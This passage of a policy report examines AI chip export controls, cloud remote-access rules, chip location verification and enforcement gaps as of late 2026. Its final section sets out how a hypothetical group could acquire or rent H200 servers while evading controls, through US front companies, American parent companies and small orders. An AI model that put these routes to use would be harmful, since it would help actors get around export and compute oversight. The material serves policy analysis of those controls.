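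Seizure totals are especially hard to interpret. The Spinoff reported in March 2026 that the price of methamphetamine in New Zealand had been plunging, even though police and customs had announced record seizures every year since 2019. The authorities may have become better at finding the drug, or there may have been more of it. After the United States introduced its control on sodium permanganate, cocaine seizures fell by 22 per cent, which researchers took as a sign that the control had worked.

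Prices and purity are better evidence because they reflect the whole market. When a shortage triples the price of a drug, customers of dealers unknown to the police pay more too. The American price data come from purchases by law enforcement, and critics have questioned how representative those are. But sampling alone would not easily explain a change as large as the one in 1995.

Some other records include people who were not already suspects. Levchenko and colleagues chose the sellers they studied from spam, whether or not the police were interested in them. The leaked vDOS database covered its paying customers, and ANOM captured the messages of every syndicate that used it. These records still leave out criminals who avoided such services, who may well have been the most careful.

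Chokepoints can be found without arrest records, which can't show how often smugglers succeed. Anyone who knew how methamphetamine was made in 1995 could have worked out that even the most careful producer needed a precursor. The same reasoning applies to equipment that only a few companies can make. It works less well for finding buyers, since one gang's purchase of a single server would not change the market price.

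## Controls on chips and cloud computing today

An AI chip goes from one of a few factories to a server maker, a distributor, a freight company and then a data centre, whose owner may rent the chip to somebody else. Far fewer companies control the early steps than the later ones, so a government can supervise the factories much more easily than the people who end up using the chips.

### From the factory to the data centre

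TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes nearly all the leading AI chips designed outside China, and it gets its most advanced machines from a single supplier, the Dutch company ASML. Fabrication meets all three conditions for a chokepoint, because nobody can skip it, very few companies can do it, and a rival factory takes years to build. Chinese substitutes have been slow to catch on. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) examined 22 notable models developed entirely in China and found that only two were trained on Chinese chips. High-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside the processor, is almost as good a chokepoint, since three companies (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) make nearly all of it.

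Controls on fabrication and memory can hold back a country that wants to make its own chips, but they matter much less to a gang, which would buy finished servers.

Server assembly is a weaker chokepoint. A few large manufacturers build most AI servers, but smaller firms build them too, and the Supermicro case suggests that a manufacturer's managers may help the buyer. Distributors are weaker still, because a buyer turned away by one reseller can try another. Freight companies are also easy to replace, and buyers who keep their servers in the country of purchase don't have to clear customs.

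Installation is a useful point of control only for large purchases. Thousands of servers need a site that analysts can find, but a few fit in rented space in an ordinary data centre.

The last step is rental. Many companies, known as neoclouds, buy AI chips mainly to rent them out, so customers have many providers to choose from. But the provider keeps the chips and can end a customer's access at any time, which nobody can do when the customer owns the server.

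### Licences in December 2026

American exporters need a licence to send advanced AI chips to China and other countries under a US arms embargo. They also need one to sell the chips to a company anywhere else whose ultimate parent is headquartered in one of those countries. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) reports that the Bureau of Industry and Security confirmed the ownership rule on 31 May 2026, after a possible 18-month gap in which Chinese companies may have bought chips without licences. Trump administration officials disputed that there was a gap.

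The newest rule is the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November. It requires a licence for exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the Bureau sees an unusually high risk of diversion. The requirement does not apply if the buyer or its ultimate parent is headquartered in the United States and the exporter reports the sale.

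The Nation Thailand's *US AI chip rules for 5 countries due Nov 19* (2026) says this exception could give American cloud companies an advantage over competitors in Thailand. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at an American server company with a hub in Malaysia, complained that the rule also burdens honest customers who have already passed background checks. He told Martin that he supported more safeguards but worried about "vilifying an entire region" (*Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, 2026).

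The exception also makes an American parent company useful to a clandestine buyer, because officials would still receive a report of the sale but would not have to approve it first.

The rule's other main target is rented computing power. Chinese companies had been using foreign data centres to rent chips that they could not lawfully import. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that a data centre will provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in an arms-embargoed country or Macau. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's summary, gives the threshold as 12 million points of total processing performance. A chip's points are its speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. An H100 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives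 it roughly 15,800 points. The threshold is therefore about 760 H100s, or 95 eight-chip servers.

Data centres that share their work count as one. The rule also covers a data centre that takes on such customers later, even if it bought its chips from somebody else. Data centres that were already over the limit have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence. Systems that only recommend products or posts are exempt.

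China can still get some American chips legally. Since January 2026, the Commerce Department has reviewed applications to sell Nvidia's H200 chips there case by case. According to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), Nvidia has stopped selling licensed H200s in China but still earned $2.4 billion there from less advanced chips in its latest quarter.

The November rule also formally repealed most of the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which the government had never enforced. The Diffusion Rule would have required licences for chip exports to almost every country and controlled the export of some model weights. The November rule restores earlier licence requirements for three groups of countries, according to Morrison Foerster, and some of those countries are neither under an arms embargo nor among the five. Worldwide licensing would have brought many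 more foreign buyers to officials' attention, including criminals in countries where chips can now be sent without a licence, but it would not have affected sales within the United States.

### Bills in Congress and checks on cloud customers

The Chip Security Act would require exported AI chips to have a way to show whether they have been diverted. It was not yet law on 4 December 2026, but Faisal reports that congressional leaders had agreed to add it and two other chip bills to the annual defence bill. On 3 December, Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval they needed. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) notes that he had never signalled support for such measures before. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the three bills will probably become law, perhaps with changes.

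The version of the Chip Security Act that a House committee passed in March gives the Commerce Department up to a year to impose the requirement and lets it choose the method, which could be location signals or "periodic on-site audits" (quoted in Rehman, 2026, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*). Rehman argues that inspections should instead be random or at very short notice, because a company that knows the date can prepare. The alleged use of dummy servers in the Supermicro case supports this argument.

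Another bill, the Remote Access Security Act, would extend the government's export-control powers to the use of chips over the internet. The House passed it in January 2026. Without such a law, the November rule relies on controlling exports of the chips to data centres, so it generally does not cover chips that never leave the United States. In a press release on 30 November, Nvidia supported writing the remote-access rules into law. The AI Overwatch Act, one of the bills attached to the defence package, also addresses remote access by Chinese companies. Its main provision would ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which are a generation newer than the H200, to China for at least 18 months.

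None of these measures would make cloud companies identify every customer. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify the identity of their foreign customers, but it had not adopted the proposal by the end of 2025. The proposed rule would not have covered a customer using an American front company. The November rule requires data centres to investigate who owns their customers, but the purpose is to find links to embargoed countries, so an apparently legitimate company owned by American or European criminals could pass.

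Nvidia goes further than the law by requiring neoclouds to tell it who their customers are and how much capacity each one needs, according to a report cited in *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (Faisal, 2026). Nvidia declined to comment and has not published the requirement. A company can enforce such a condition while its chips are scarce, but this may be harder when competitors have chips to spare.

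### Verifying where a chip is

Location verification checks how far a chip is from a trusted server by timing the chip's reply to a message. The reply carries a digital signature that other chips can't produce. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond. If the reply arrives within one millisecond, the chip can be no more than 100 kilometres away, because the signal has to travel there and back. A slow reply proves much less, since the chip may be far away or the network may be busy.

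The method would expose the use of replica servers, a fraud that inspectors have reportedly faced, because a replica could not give the right answer. It could also show that a chip sold to a Malaysian company was still in the region. But Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology that the method is accurate to about 20 miles at best. That is too coarse to tell neighbouring data centres apart, and sometimes too coarse to tell Singapore from the Malaysian city of Johor Bahru, just across the water.

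The method can't show who is using the chip or for what. A well-resourced owner might also be able to fake a chip's location. A chip disconnected from the internet doesn't reply, so the method only works if somebody investigates the chips that stop replying.

Nvidia's own tool, Fleet Intelligence, combines these delays with data that servers report about themselves, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). On 30 November Nvidia announced that neoclouds outside the United States would have to use it, but did not say when. The tool covers more than 100,000 chips, while Epoch AI's median estimate is that computing power equivalent to 660,000 H100s had been smuggled to China by the end of 2025. The tool relies on signed reports that work only on Nvidia's Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, not on the H100 or H200, according to Voltgrid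 News.

The announcement came after a long argument about whether such tracking was possible. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a congressman and former physicist who co-sponsored the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had privately told him they could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia did not respond to requests to confirm this. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, points to working prototypes on H100s and argues that the system would never be deployed globally if it first had to be proven at that scale.

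The security objections are more persuasive than the claim that tracking is impossible. Thieves and foreign spies would value a map of where a company keeps its chips, and any software that reports on a chip gives hackers one more thing to attack. Nvidia argued in 2025 that back doors and remote off switches would make its chips less safe for everyone. Customers who do secret work on isolated networks can't let their chips answer messages from outside, though on-site audits could replace those signals. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), notes that the draft bill excludes consumer hardware, avoids mandatory off switches, and bans features that would weaken a chip's security.

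Foster wants to go further. He told Reuters in 2025 that unlicensed chips should not be able to start up, and in November 2026 he said he would introduce a bill requiring a licence to operate an advanced chip. The authorities could then refuse to renew a criminal's licence after discovering him, a power similar to the one an AI company has over an account. Licensing would also make the security objections much more serious, because a hacker who broke into the system might be able to shut down honest companies' data centres.

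### Who enforces the rules

The Bureau of Industry and Security has a small budget for the work it has to do. In June 2025, CNAS put the Bureau's total budget at $191 million and found that its enforcement funding had fallen in real terms as its duties grew. The Bureau spent about $55 million a year on enforcement, while smugglers probably made $140 million in profit from just three reported cases. CNAS supported a White House request to raise the 2026 budget to $313 million and argued that extra fines would probably cover the cost.

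Few of the Bureau's officers work abroad. In 2024 a single officer was responsible for Southeast Asia and Australia. In the early 2020s the Bureau made somewhat more than 1,000 inspections abroad each year, covering all types of controlled goods. Even if it devoted all of these inspections to AI chips, it could not regularly visit every small buyer.

The Bureau therefore depends heavily on sellers to check their own customers. American officials reportedly found gaps in Nvidia's checks in October 2026, according to *NVIDIA's Smuggling Problem Is Getting Worse* (Dent, 2026). Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, had earlier said there was no evidence of diversion, but on 3 December he acknowledged to senators that computers containing the company's chips are being smuggled into China. Since November, Nvidia has created a board committee on export controls and begun looking for a chief compliance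 officer. It also says it will keep visiting customers after delivery to check that the chips are still there.

*Mapping the Chip Smuggling Pipeline and Improving Export Control Compliance*, a CSIS study by Harithas, suggests ways to make better use of the Bureau's limited staff. The government would certify chip distributors, and exporters would have to use approved freight companies, chosen at the time of sale. Shipping documents would be digital, making them harder to forge than paper ones. Freight companies would have to tell the Bureau when a consignment did not arrive on time, so inspectors would know where to make spot checks.

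These proposals would strengthen two weak chokepoints by reducing the number of companies smugglers could use. However, smugglers might set up or bribe a certified company. Certification would also cost small distributors more than large ones, which might leave honest buyers with less choice.

### Controls that would catch a criminal at home

Controls that look for missing servers would not catch a criminal who buys servers in a permitted country and keeps them there, because he has not diverted anything. Location verification and approved freight companies would not stop him either, since the servers would go to the right address and stay where he said they were.

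Checks on ownership are more likely to work. An investigator who traces a front company's money to a Chinese parent could use the same method to find a criminal owner, if the seller's rules required him to look for one. Certified distributors could do this at the point of sale. CNAS also proposes that companies notify the Bureau when they export controlled chips or transfer ownership of them, which would help reveal a gang that built a large cluster from second-hand machines. The system would cover buyers in the United States only if Congress extended it to domestic sales.

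CNAS's proposal to reward whistleblowers could also work against gangs inside the United States. The American financial regulator's reward scheme has helped collect between $7 billion and $22 billion in penalties since 2011. Even a well-hidden gang needs accountants, engineers and salespeople, any of whom might take a reward. But the proposal is aimed at export violations, which a gang that exports nothing may not commit, so the reward would have to cover fraud or money laundering too.

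Wider checks would mostly inconvenience honest people. Suppose one in 10,000 buyers of small orders is a criminal, and a check flags half of the criminals and 1 per cent of everyone else. Only about one flagged buyer in 200 would be a criminal. An investigator could reasonably spend days on each suspicious $450 million order, but not on each order for a few servers.

### A thousand servers and ten servers

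The test group could try to buy 1,000 eight-chip H200 servers, enough to train a large model, or ten, enough to run several copies of an existing model. The figures below use the server price, power needs and rental rates from the training estimate.

| | 1,000 servers | 10 servers |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 8,000 | 80 |
| Purchase price | $450 million | $4.5 million |
| Maximum power before cooling | About 12 megawatts | About 120 kilowatts |
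| Rent for the same number of chips for a year | $105 million to $210 million | $1.1 million to $2.1 million |
| Copies of Kimi K3 the servers could hold | About 500 | About 5 |
| Size compared with the remote-access threshold | More than 10 times as large | About a tenth |

The group would not need an export licence to buy 1,000 servers through a front company in the United States. But the order would be almost four times as large as the one that led Nvidia's staff to inspect an installation, and the group would have to keep deceiving its suppliers and bankers for months, as it would with the training cluster. If the front company claimed to be a neocloud, Nvidia might also ask for a list of its customers. A careful seller would probably catch the group, but given Nvidia's record of checks, that can't be relied on.

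The group would find it harder to buy the chips in Malaysia, because the sale would now need a licence. American officials, who can consult intelligence agencies, would examine the buyer first. A buyer with an American parent company could avoid the licence, but the exporter would still have to file a report. The group might find it easier to buy in a country where American exporters can ship the chips without a licence.

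Renting 8,000 chips would avoid most of the cost of buying them. Even if the order far exceeded the threshold, the remote-access rule would apply only if the renter were headquartered in an embargoed country or Macau. But a provider would look closely at a new customer who wanted to spend more than $100 million a year.

Ten servers would be much easier to get. Greg Lui allegedly ordered 27 at once, and businesses and universities buy such quantities for ordinary reasons. In the United States, the group would need a front company with a plausible purpose, a clean bank account and space in a data centre, and no current chip control is likely to stop the purchase. In Malaysia, the new rule would require a licence even for ten servers unless the buyer had an American parent company, so it could catch a small buyer there.

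The group could also rent 80 chips for less than $6,000 a day and stop whenever it liked. A cloud company might check little more than the group's payment card. But the company could later give its records to the police and shut down the servers, so a group that planned to use the chips for years might prefer to buy its own for $4.5 million.
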